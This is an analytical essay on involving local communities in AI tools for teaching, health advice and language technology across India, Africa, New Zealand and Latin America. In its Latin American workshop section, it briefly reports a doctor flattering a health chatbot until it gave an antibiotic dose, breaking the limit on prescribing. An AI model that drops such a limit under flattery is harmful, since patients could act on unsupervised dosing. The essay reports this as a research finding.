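In *Shiksha Copilot*, Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2025) followed 1,043 teachers and 23 curators in Karnataka from December 2024 to March 2025. The curators checked the AI's drafts first, and the system stored each draft with its corrected version so the researchers could count the changes. Some of the researchers had designed the tool.

The curators edited only 314 of the 7,744 content blocks in the English plans (4.1%), and about 70% of those edits changed just the layout, such as line breaks and bold type. The other 92 or so edits, 1.2% of all blocks, changed the substance. Many of these corrected wrong answer options in multiple-choice questions, errors that a teacher from anywhere could have caught.

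The curators had done more important work earlier, when they rewrote the learning objectives that the AI had drafted for each chapter. The drafts were often superficial. For a lesson on the reflection of light, they covered basic definitions but left out how images form and the types of mirror. The system then generated the lesson plan from the rewritten objectives. One curator thought that the objectives needed an expert teacher, but that an ordinary teacher could spot the few mistakes in the plans.

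In Kannada, by contrast, curators edited 94.4% of the blocks in the 26 translated plans that the researchers analysed, nearly always to fix the language. For example, the software had used a wrong word for multiplication and had translated "mirrors" with a word for glasses. The corrections made the plans usable, but a model that wrote better Kannada would make much of this work unnecessary, as happened with the Swahili model behind PROMPTS.

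The edit counts also depend on who checked the plans. Only one curator reviewed each plan, and the share of blocks a curator changed ranged from 0% to 16.7%. A stricter team might have found more problems in the English plans.

### What teachers did with the plans

Teachers could change their own copies of the curated plans, but they modified only 85 of the 5,542 they created, or 1.5%. Dennison and colleagues do not read this as a sign that teachers trusted the plans blindly. In interviews, experienced teachers said they adapted the plans in their heads, using ideas from training sessions, colleagues and WhatsApp groups.

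There are other possible explanations. Only 146 teachers had access to AI editing, and the rest had to make changes by hand, usually on a phone. Many teachers also needed the plans as official records for inspectors, so they may have had little reason to improve them. Most users (61%) logged in on just one day, when they produced everything they needed for the term.

Teachers rated about 85% of the plans "very good". They liked examples from their own state, such as a science lesson that explained rusting through the salty air of the Karnataka coast. But some examples came from parts of the state that pupils did not know, and "beginner" material sometimes assumed number skills that a class did not have. The plans also had no pictures, which made a lesson on parallelograms hard to follow.

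Several teachers wanted to share activities that had worked in their classrooms, but the tool kept each teacher's changes in a private copy. Every teacher therefore received the curators' knowledge but little of what other teachers had learned. The developers did act on one request from teachers. In the last month, they added a way to generate test papers, which teachers used to make 211 papers.

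### Did the tool save time or improve teaching?

Teachers filled in a survey before they received the tool and again three months later. The 406 who completed both reported spending 2.02 fewer hours a week on lesson planning. Their stress from teaching demands fell by 0.72 points on a seven-point scale.

There was no control group, so these figures may include changes that would have happened anyway. A rough calculation suggests that they do. Teachers who used the tool on a single day reported saving 1.5 hours a week, which over a ten-week term comes to:

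1.5 × 10 = 15 hours

Single-day users made an average of 2.6 plans each. Before the tool, a plan took 45 to 90 minutes to write, so even at the upper figure these plans would have taken:

2.6 × 1.5 = 3.9 hours

Teachers may have saved some of the other 11 hours by spending less time looking for activities. But they may also plan less towards the end of a school year, or rate a new tool generously. Teachers who used the tool on several days reported saving 2.64 hours a week, about 1.1 hours more than those who used it on a single day. That difference may be a better indication of the tool's effect, though more enthusiastic users may differ in other ways.

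Teachers and their mentors also described more classroom activities and less lecturing. This finding comes from interviews, surveys and logs. The researchers did not measure whether pupils learned more. Staffing limited what any lesson plan could do. One teacher's school, for example, had three teachers for seven classes.

The study cannot show how much the curators' checking helped teachers, because every teacher received checked plans. The edits suggest that checking was essential in Kannada and useful for the English objectives, but mattered little for the rest of the English text.

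### Samiksha: local people as judges

Local people can also decide what counts as a good answer. Samiksha, a project to test language models in India, asked them to do this on a large scale. Its partners are Microsoft Research; the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in AI; and Karya, which pays people in India for data work.

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot on health care. Researchers interviewed five civil society groups about what people ask and what makes a good reply, then turned the interviews into topics and scoring criteria. Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam wrote 810 questions, and 23 people judged three models' answers. The questions included whether women who wear jeans all the time, especially at night, are less likely to have children, and whether papaya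 leaves help with dengue, neither of which would be likely to appear in a translated medical exam.

The groups did not all want the same kind of answer. One favoured reassuring answers, even slightly optimistic ones, as long as they sent the person to a clinic. Another wanted complete facts with references. The researchers had to combine these views into one set of criteria, so the "community" standard was partly their own work.

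The judges were confident about whether an answer was clear or relevant but understandably found accuracy hard to assess, since a person who asks whether papaya leaves cure dengue does not know the answer. For the full project, *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) therefore replaced accuracy with trust. Judges said whether they would believe an answer completely, only after checking it, or only with an expert's confirmation. Trust is easier for judges to assess, but people can trust a false statement.

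The full version drew on 14 civil society groups. It contains 23,785 questions on health care, law, education and finance in 11 languages, including Indian English. The results were launched in December 2025, according to Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025). Native speakers scored answers from 14 models from 1 to 3 for content, language, trust and knowledge of the local context. Four language models scored the same answers.

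The two sets of judges ranked the models quite differently. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Here it was 0.27. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so this is what tau would be if people and AI judges agreed on the order of 58 pairs and disagreed on 33:

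(58 − 33) ÷ 91 ≈ 0.27

The AI judges ranked GPT-5 first, while people ranked it last. A developer who relied on automatic scores could have chosen the model that local users liked least. Reviewers found GPT-5's answers long and full of jargon, with little advice that people in India could act on.

But people judged GPT-5 differently depending on how the researchers asked. When people compared two answers side by side and picked the better one, GPT-5 came second out of 14 models. When they scored single answers, only 0.25 points separated the best model from the worst. The case of GPT-5 is good evidence that automatic judges are an unreliable substitute for people, but weaker evidence that Indian users dislike GPT-5.

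Some of the faults that local judges found are simple to fix. Several answers to questions in Bengali assumed that the user lived in Bangladesh and recommended Bangladeshi payment apps or cited Bangladeshi labour law. The researchers had not told the models where the user was, and adding a line to the prompt with the user's location might have fixed the problem. The researchers needed local people to notice it, but may not have needed their continued help to solve it.

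### Did community and expert judgements agree?

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* says that experts reviewed a representative sample of the community's ratings and that these "aligned with expert judgment", but it gives no figure for the agreement. Bhat and colleagues report that 11 experts from six civil society groups attended workshops and rated a small set of selected answers. Their section on the workshops does not report how often the experts agreed with the community judges either. There was no workshop on law, and the discussions dealt mainly with answers in English, although ten of the project's 11 languages are Indian. The claim of agreement may be true, but there is too little evidence to rely on it.

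The experts did raise points that an ordinary user could easily miss. Health experts objected to answers that suggested yoga or a home remedy alongside advice to see a doctor, because frightened people may choose the remedy and delay treatment. A user might rate such an answer as helpful. An education expert from Nagaland, in India's north-east, said that models recommended courses in digital technology, whereas many young people there hope to move to a big city and train in beauty and spa work. Community judges and experts seem to notice different things, so a project that needs both kinds of judgement can't save money by using only one group.

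Samiksha tested models but did not build a service, so it cannot show whether community involvement improves one. But human ratings did improve one of its AI judges, Sarvam-M. When the researchers added examples of these ratings to Sarvam-M's prompt, its agreement with people rose by 80% on Kendall's tau, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in its ranking. A second judge, which had agreed with people more to begin with, gained much less. Ratings collected once were enough for Sarvam-M's large gain, but nobody has tested how long they would remain a good guide as models and users change.

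### Co-design in a refugee camp

The longest collaboration with teachers concerns lessons about AI rather than an AI system. MIT RAISE, an AI education programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the RAICA (Responsible AI for Computational Action) curriculum. Pupils study topics such as how computers recognise images, then design an AI project for a cause they care about. In 2022 the team began working with ADAI Circle, a non-profit in the Dzaleka refugee camp in Malawi that trains refugees and local young people in technology.

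The two teams held weekly meetings, recorded lessons, reviewed pupils' projects and ran surveys. As a result, they added systematic help with vocabulary for pupils who speak several languages. They found new ways to explain "design values" and "community", chose examples more carefully, and made the materials usable in print and on different devices.

Some of these changes, such as the new explanations of "community", would have been hard to plan from Massachusetts. Others look like changes a good editor might have suggested at the start. MIT RAISE reports no results for pupils. It planned to try three revised modules with a group of 15, which is enough to find confusing lessons but far too few to measure what years of co-design added. Measuring that would also require a comparison group using the original modules.

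### Trials that measured learning

Trials of AI tutors come closer to measuring what parents and ministries want to know, because they test pupils. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reviews such trials from 2023 to 2026.

This 2026 survey compares only studies that compared students with and without access to AI and tested both groups without it. The studies include 839 high school students in Turkey and university students in Munich and Berlin. This design can show whether a tool helps people learn, but not whether local involvement improved the tool, because everyone in a given AI group used the same version.

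One trial in the survey, an after-school programme in Edo State, Nigeria, randomly assigned 759 secondary pupils to practise English with a general chatbot or to a group without AI. Local teachers led the sessions. The researchers also calculated a combined result that included AI and digital skills. The survey leaves it out because the programme taught those skills directly, so the combined result is weak evidence about learning in general.

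The Edo programme complicates the case for deep adaptation because it used a general model, without a regional model or a team of curators. Any gain in English would therefore not have required deep adaptation, though an adapted chatbot might have done better. The trial also cannot show how much the teachers contributed, because no group used the chatbot without them. English is a favourable subject for a general chatbot because models handle it best, so the same programme in Igbo would be a harder test.

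Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, comes from Rising Academies, a school network based in Ghana. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) describes a study of pupils in grades 3 to 9 at the network's schools. Two groups had normal maths lessons, and one of them also used Rori during study hall for two 30-minute sessions a week. Both groups took a maths test twice, eight months apart.

The study compared similar schools using a method called difference-in-differences:

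effect = (change in scores with Rori) − (change in scores without Rori)

In an invented example, scores rise from 20 to 26 with Rori and from 21 to 24 without it. The estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 points. Subtracting the comparison group's gain removes the progress pupils would have made anyway, as long as both groups would have improved at the same rate without Rori.

The pupils who used Rori also spent more time on maths. They had two half-hour sessions a week, or 30 hours over 30 school weeks, and a workbook might have produced part of the gain in the same time. The study doesn't test the effect of local content either. A local organisation made Rori, but the more than 500 short lessons follow an international framework of maths standards. Maths may also need less adaptation than history or health advice.

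*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial in which 165 secondary pupils had sessions with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching. Human tutors reviewed each message that LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it. Pupils with the supervised AI did at least as well as those with a human tutor on every measure of learning. But no pupils used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial does not show whether the reviews improved learning. It also took place in a rich, English-speaking country, where any cultural mismatch with the model should be small.

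### How to test sustained collaboration directly

None of these studies compares sustained collaboration with one-off adaptation of the same system. A trial in Karnataka could do so with three groups of schools:

| Group | Start of the trial | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| General | A general model with the state's textbooks and a prompt that names the place | No local revision |
| One-off | The same model, adapted by local teachers | No local revision |
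| Sustained | The same adapted version | Local teachers revise it every term |

On the first day, the one-off and sustained groups would have identical systems, so later differences would come from the revisions. If a better model came out, all three groups would have to switch to it at the same time. Otherwise the trial would partly measure the effect of the new model.

The teachers who revise the system should work in schools outside the trial. Teachers who help build a tool may use it more enthusiastically, and their pupils could benefit from that even if the revisions were useless. Neighbouring schools should also be in the same trial group, because the Shiksha Copilot study found that teachers share material through WhatsApp and local meetings.

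The main outcome should be pupils' scores on a test of the state curriculum, taken without AI. Each term, teachers could also rate sample lesson plans for accuracy, level and local fit, without knowing which group each plan came from. Researchers should record how long teachers spend on corrections and how many still use the tool.

Two school years would be a sensible minimum for a trial. A one-off adaptation may work well until a textbook or policy changes, so a ten-week trial would favour it. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a faster approach, in which teachers in Britain ran parallel randomised trials of an AI tutor in biology, chemistry and physics. Such short trials can keep up with new software, but they are poorly suited to detecting a slow decline.

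The trial would have to be large, because the difference between two versions of one tool is probably small. A standard formula gives the number of pupils needed in each group:

pupils per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations of the test score. The other two numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size and a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. For a difference of 0.2, the formula gives 392 pupils.

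Pupils in the same school tend to have similar scores, so each additional pupil from a school adds less information. Suppose researchers test 30 pupils per school and 15% of the variation in scores lies between schools. They then need to multiply the number of pupils by:

1 + (30 − 1) × 0.15 = 5.35

That makes about 2,100 pupils, or 70 schools, in each group and 210 schools in all. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would require four times as many, about 840 schools. The Shiksha Copilot study reached 757. Testing pupils at the start of the trial would reduce these numbers, while keeping neighbouring schools in the same group would increase them.

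Testing about 6,300 pupils several times would probably cost more than the collaboration. Ten teachers working on revisions for three hours a week over 40 weeks would spend 1,200 hours a year. That is about 17 hours for each of the 70 schools in the sustained group, but only 1.6 hours per school if the same revisions served 757 schools. The one-off group should receive extra support of equal value, such as more teacher training. Otherwise, a better result in the sustained group might only show that more money helps.

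A project that already revises its system could run a much easier test, which would take only a few days of teachers' time. It would keep a copy of the first version and, a year later, put 200 new questions from users to both versions, running on the same model. Local teachers who had not worked on either version would choose the better answer to each question. If the revisions had made no difference, each version would win about half the time, give or take seven percentage points, so a revised version that won 60% would be clearly better. The test would not show whether pupils learned more.

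## Who speaks for a community, and who bears the cost?

Ten teachers could revise lesson plans for hundreds of schools, which keeps the cost of collaboration low but gives those ten a lot of influence over what everyone else's pupils learn. Critics of participation ask who chose the ten and who profits from their work, and both questions would remain even if the lesson plans improved.

### A few people standing in for millions

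About 8 million South Africans speak isiXhosa as their first language. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) recorded eight of them for a new speech recognition dataset, described in *The Esethu Framework*. Half of the speakers were women, and the group included people born in three provinces, but nobody was over 40 and all eight had some education beyond school.

Even these eight differed in how they spoke. Some read numbers aloud in English, and the project asked them to use isiXhosa instead, to preserve forms that may be dying out. Almost none of the language's speakers had a say in which isiXhosa to record. The project's choice makes sense for preserving the language, but less so for training a voice assistant if many customers read out phone numbers in English.

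A small group can still produce something useful. Further training on the recordings cut an existing model's word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%. But the test used only 40 minutes of recordings from two of the speakers, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model transcribes a 70-year-old's speech. CulturalRiddles has the same weakness, because most communities had only one or two writers.

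Māori speakers face a similar choice about which form of their language to support. According to Telkom University's *Māori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, ChatGPT writes fluent Māori in the standard form that schools teach. Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato wants tools for particular dialects, and argues in Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026) that much of the language's richness is in its dialects. Keegan hopes that individual tribes will eventually have their own language models. These would represent each tribe better, but a smaller group has fewer people to supply data, check the output and pay for the work.

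The usual reply to the objection about representation is that if a project consults no isiXhosa speakers, engineers who may not speak the language decide how it should sound. This is a good reason to consult eight people, but it does not justify presenting their choices as the community's.

Projects can also reduce this problem. Rajab and colleagues published each speaker's age range, education and birthplace, so later researchers can see who is missing. Shiksha Copilot offers teachers examples from several regions, so no single region has to represent Karnataka. When local groups disagree, as Samiksha's did over whether health answers should reassure people or give them all the facts, developers can report each group's ratings separately instead of averaging them.

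### When participation changes nothing

A second objection is that a project can consult people at length and still leave them with no more power than before. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) show that this problem is much older than AI. In the 1920s, British administrators in Africa governed through local chiefs, which made it look as if local people took part in colonial rule. In the 1970s and 1980s, American companies involved office workers in designing the technology they would use. The companies wanted better products at lower cost, whether or not the workers benefited.

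In the same period, Scandinavian researchers also brought workers into decisions about new technology, but they did so to strengthen unions in negotiations with employers and to give workers more control over their tasks. The two approaches might have looked similar to an observer at a design meeting, but they differed in whether workers could change a decision that management had already made.

Birhane and colleagues still want more participation in AI. Most of them worked at Google or its AI laboratory, DeepMind, so they were criticising a practice their own employers could use to look good. They quote Sherry Arnstein, who wrote that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

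*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) calls the misleading use of participation exercises "participation-washing". It divides participation into work, consultation and justice, each with its own standard. Projects should recognise that rating a chatbot's answers is work. Consultation has to suit the particular place, and participation as justice has to be genuine and long-term. A company that pays people for an afternoon of ratings and then advertises a partnership with their community has met only the standard for work.

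People can also contribute to AI without knowing it. Birhane and colleagues argue that people participate only if they know they are participating. By that test, people whose Māori web pages ended up in a chatbot's training data did not participate, although the chatbot's Māori depends on their writing.

Paying people answers part of this objection. Rajab and colleagues paid their speakers, and Keegan's team used a grant from Google to pay Ngaringi Katipa, the translator and educator whose voice they recorded. But paying someone for their hours does not settle who may use the recordings ten years later, or for what purpose.

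### Who controls the data?

Several groups have tried to settle that in advance. The table compares three African arrangements with two that Indigenous peoples developed.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who is paid | What outsiders may do | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masakhane | Researchers, often within a funder's terms | Depends on the project; contributors can become authors | Depends on each dataset's licence | Translation research with dozens of authors |
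| Te Hiku Media | A media organisation that belongs to five tribes | Public grants support its research team | Apply for access and sign an agreement | Working speech tools |
| CARE principles | Whoever adopts them | No set rule | No binding terms | Guidance for other projects |
| Nwulite Obodo licence | The dataset's provider | The provider can ask for money, computing or training | Free use, except that users in high-income countries must give something back | One dataset by April 2026 |
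| Esethu licence | The organisations that curate the data | Speakers; fees must fund new recordings | Free research use; non-African companies pay for commercial use | Ten hours of speech |

Masakhane is a network of researchers working on language technology for African languages. Its 2020 study of machine translation lists 47 authors, giving scientific credit to people who might elsewhere have been anonymous data workers. But credit does not give them control over the data. Masakhane's Wilhelmina Nekoto and colleagues collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. According to Rajab and colleagues, the team could not release the collection because no African-centred licence existed that would benefit the data's creators.

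Te Hiku Media has much firmer control. It began as a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand in 1990 and holds around 1,000 hours of recorded speech, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of this material, not its owner. Its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence requires any benefit from the data to go back to the people it came from.

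In *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, Kukutai (2024) explains that developers who want to use Te Hiku's language software must sign a legally binding agreement. They agree not to use the software for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build their own collections of Māori text or speech.

Te Hiku is also the best evidence that locally controlled technology can work well. Its speech recognition is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. In an update on *Data Science platform*, a page from New Zealand's business ministry, Te Hiku reports that the model it released in early 2023 was at least 50% more accurate than Meta's and OpenAI's in both languages. Those Meta and OpenAI models are now several generations old. Te Hiku credits its results to its relationships with Māori communities, though 30 years of recordings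 and a large grant must have helped too.

Other communities may find Te Hiku hard to copy. Kukutai points out that Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population, that their tribes have considerable economic and political power, and that the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi upholds Māori authority over their treasures, which many now take to include data. Few of the communities with the lowest scores on CulturalRiddles have anything comparable.

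The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are easier to adopt because they require less. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles give a community grounds for objecting to a project but do not oblige anyone to listen. Kukutai describes a related tool, digital labels that communities attach to recordings and research data to state their conditions for use. The labels also have no legal force.

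Both African licences treat users differently depending on where they are. *NOODL* (Tarkowski, 2026), a report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, examines the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License. Mozilla projects had supported the licence's development, but Tarkowski is frank about its weaknesses. The licence's designers argue that equal terms are unfair when users have unequal resources. For example, if a Nairobi researcher and a multinational can both download a dataset for free, the multinational will probably be first to sell a product based on it.

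Under this licence, users in most countries can use the data freely if they credit the source and share what they make from it on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit specified by the dataset's provider. In April 2026 this rule did not cover China, which the World Bank does not class as high-income, so a Portuguese university would have to provide a benefit but a large Chinese technology company would not.

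The only dataset to use the licence so far contains speech in Dholuo, which has about 5 million speakers. People who helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops. But the licence does not require a community vote on what benefit to ask for, and Tarkowski doubts that providers could make a company pay if it ignored the terms.

The Esethu licence, which Rajab and colleagues modelled partly on Nwulite Obodo, favours only Africa. A company counts as African if it has its headquarters on the continent or if Africans are its largest shareholders. Although Rajab and colleagues say the framework keeps ownership with the language community, the published extracts of the commercial agreement mention only the two organisations that signed it. Fees go to one of them, which must spend the money on new data, and the extracts give the eight speakers no vote.

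None of these licences can recover what developers have already taken from the open web, and tight control also has drawbacks for speakers. Te Hiku acknowledges that communities sometimes withhold knowledge to protect it and so keep it from their own people. This matters a great deal to Te Hiku because 84% of its tribes' members live outside the region. The interests of a language's developers also conflict with those of its other speakers. Local companies may benefit if a licence slows a foreign competitor, but a pregnant woman who needs advice tonight is better off with whichever chatbot handles her language well. When commercial models overtook Jacaranda Health's Swahili model, mothers stood to gain from the switch.

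The African licences, which charge richer users instead of shutting them out, are therefore a sensible compromise in principle. But each covers only one small dataset, so it is not yet clear that anyone will pay.

### What participants in Latin America asked for

Arguments about what communities want often leave out what people say when asked. For *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), Peters, Espinoza and colleagues held eight workshops in May and June 2024 with 108 Latin Americans in Peru, Argentina and Britain. Participants made up stories about health conversations from simple drawings, then talked to a chatbot, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which played a character from their story.

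Most of their requests were practical. They asked for a service that would work over WhatsApp in remote areas, help people between appointments, and provide information on which clinics, foods and medicines were available nearby and at what price. They also wanted it to show empathy, though one group in Argentina discussed at length how a company could abuse that empathy to sell more services.

Participants also set limits. Some insisted that a chatbot should never pretend to be human, diagnose an illness, prescribe medicine or share patients' data. Others feared that clinics would use it as a reason to make doctors and nurses harder to reach. The limit on prescribing was easy to break. A doctor in Córdoba flattered the chatbot, told it "I'm going to fall in love with you", and got it to give the dose of an antibiotic.

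Few of these requests concern culture in the narrow sense. Peters and colleagues conclude that local people do not separate culture from money, transport and politics. If a chatbot recommends an electric air filter to someone whose house has frequent power cuts and no glass in the windows, the advice will seem foreign whether or not the cause is cultural.

The workshops also had representation problems. Nearly half of the participants were health or computing professionals, and everyone had to speak Spanish, although Peru has 48 Indigenous languages. The researchers held most sessions separately for professionals and laypeople, because patients may not speak freely in front of doctors. But this kind of arrangement could not bring in people whose families would not have let them attend.

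### Should a model agree with the majority?

In Huancayo, a city in the Peruvian Andes, participants described husbands and in-laws who often stop women from going to the doctor, especially if the doctor is a man. Another participant described older relatives who see no need for a clinic birth because women's bodies "are made to have children". Suppose most people in a district agree with those relatives, and a pregnant woman there asks a chatbot whether she should go to the clinic.

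The chatbot could take account of the local norm in three ways, which people often confuse:

- **Knowing** the norm means recognising that she may need her family's permission. Without that knowledge, the chatbot might simply tell her to book an appointment, which could be useless advice.
- **Respecting** it means taking her situation seriously without insulting her family. The chatbot could ask who makes such decisions at home, look for a female doctor, or suggest how to raise the subject with her mother-in-law.
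- **Endorsing** it means telling her that her husband should decide.

A chatbot can know and respect a norm without endorsing it. The participants themselves described these customs as obstacles to care and did not ask for a chatbot that endorsed them.

Some people would go further and have models match local opinion on values too. Their best argument is that communities should govern themselves, and a company in California has no mandate to correct the morals of Peru or Cameroon. People there also have good historical reason to resent outsiders who try. The Cameroonian teacher who felt that an AI tool was "imposing another culture" was making this complaint. Another argument is practical, that a user who feels lectured may stop listening to the medical advice.

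The opposing argument is that a majority does not speak for the woman who is asking. More Indians in the Pew survey called military rule "very good" than "very bad", but an Indian who wants to understand the case for elections is not asking for the most popular answer. Opinions also change, and a model that repeats last decade's majority view to millions of users could slow that change. Developers who learn local values by consulting respected members of a community may also hear mainly from husbands and in-laws.

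Much of the disagreement disappears once the task is clear. A model should follow local practice on food, greetings and forms of address, because this harms nobody. If someone asks what Indians think of military rule, it should report the figures accurately. When following a norm could injure the person asking, as with a dangerous pregnancy, the model should tell her, however tactfully, that she needs medical care. Local clinicians and women's organisations are better placed than a foreign company to decide when a norm is too dangerous to follow, and they can do so without endorsing the majority view.

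A pupil might ask a school chatbot whether homosexuality is wrong, in a country where most people think it is and the law punishes it. The chatbot doesn't need to condemn the pupil. But it is much less clear whether it should contradict the majority or only explain that people disagree, when a frank conversation on a shared phone could put the pupil in danger. Reasonable people who accept everything above could still differ on which it should do.

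Peters and colleagues suggest a chatbot that relies on "humility and tolerance rather than cultural mirroring". It would ask about a user's circumstances instead of inferring them from nationality, so it could also help people from communities that barely appear in its training data. They acknowledge that this approach has risks, and they did not build or test such a system. Someone in pain may not want to answer questions about family life first.

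### Who pays after the pilot?

A community that controls its data still needs money for servers, staff and new recordings. Te Hiku has one of the largest grants for this kind of work. RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori for 21st century* (2019) reports that the New Zealand government awarded Te Hiku and its partner, Dragonfly Data Science, NZ$13 million over seven years:

13 ÷ 7 ≈ NZ$1.9 million a year

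The grant supported a team of engineers and data scientists, who work with one of the fastest AI servers in the country. The grant comes from a NZ$49 million programme that, according to MBIE, runs from 2020 to 2027, so even this unusually well-funded project will soon need other funding.

Other public money is uncertain too. In planning for 2026/27, Te Māngai Pāho, which funds Māori-language media, expected to lose NZ$16 million of time-limited funding, about a quarter of its total. Te Hiku may also be unable to sell some of what it makes. RNZ (2024) listed conditions that apparently govern Te Hiku's use of archive recordings, and one of them rules out financial gain. That protects the speakers from exploitation but removes one way to pay for upkeep.

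The Waikato voice project shows that some tools cost little to make but can be hard to keep running. The team used less than eight hours of recordings and free software that can run on a single computer. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell the synthetic voice from a human one, they were right only 65% of the time. Keegan is discussing with three tribes how they could become the voice's guardians. A company in Wellington donated the web hosting and computing for only one year, so the tribes may have to pay for them after that.

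Rajab and colleagues hope that licence fees will make such work pay for itself. They project that their dataset could grow from 10 hours to 893 within a year. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of what the dataset cost to create and grows by 20% each quarter. On a plain reading, the first year's income, as a share of that cost, would be:

3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16%

If new recordings cost as much per hour as the first ten did, that would pay for about 1.6 more hours. Reaching 893 hours would require much cheaper recording or much faster sales growth. Rajab and colleagues report no licence income so far.

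Whoever pays usually gains some influence. Tarkowski reports that funders of African datasets typically require projects to give up all rights to the data, although Google attached no conditions to its grant for the Waikato voice, according to Keegan. If a state took over checking Shiksha Copilot's lesson plans, it could make the work permanent, since it has to review its textbooks anyway. But the state would also choose the reviewers, and teachers who disagreed with the official curriculum might find it harder to be heard.
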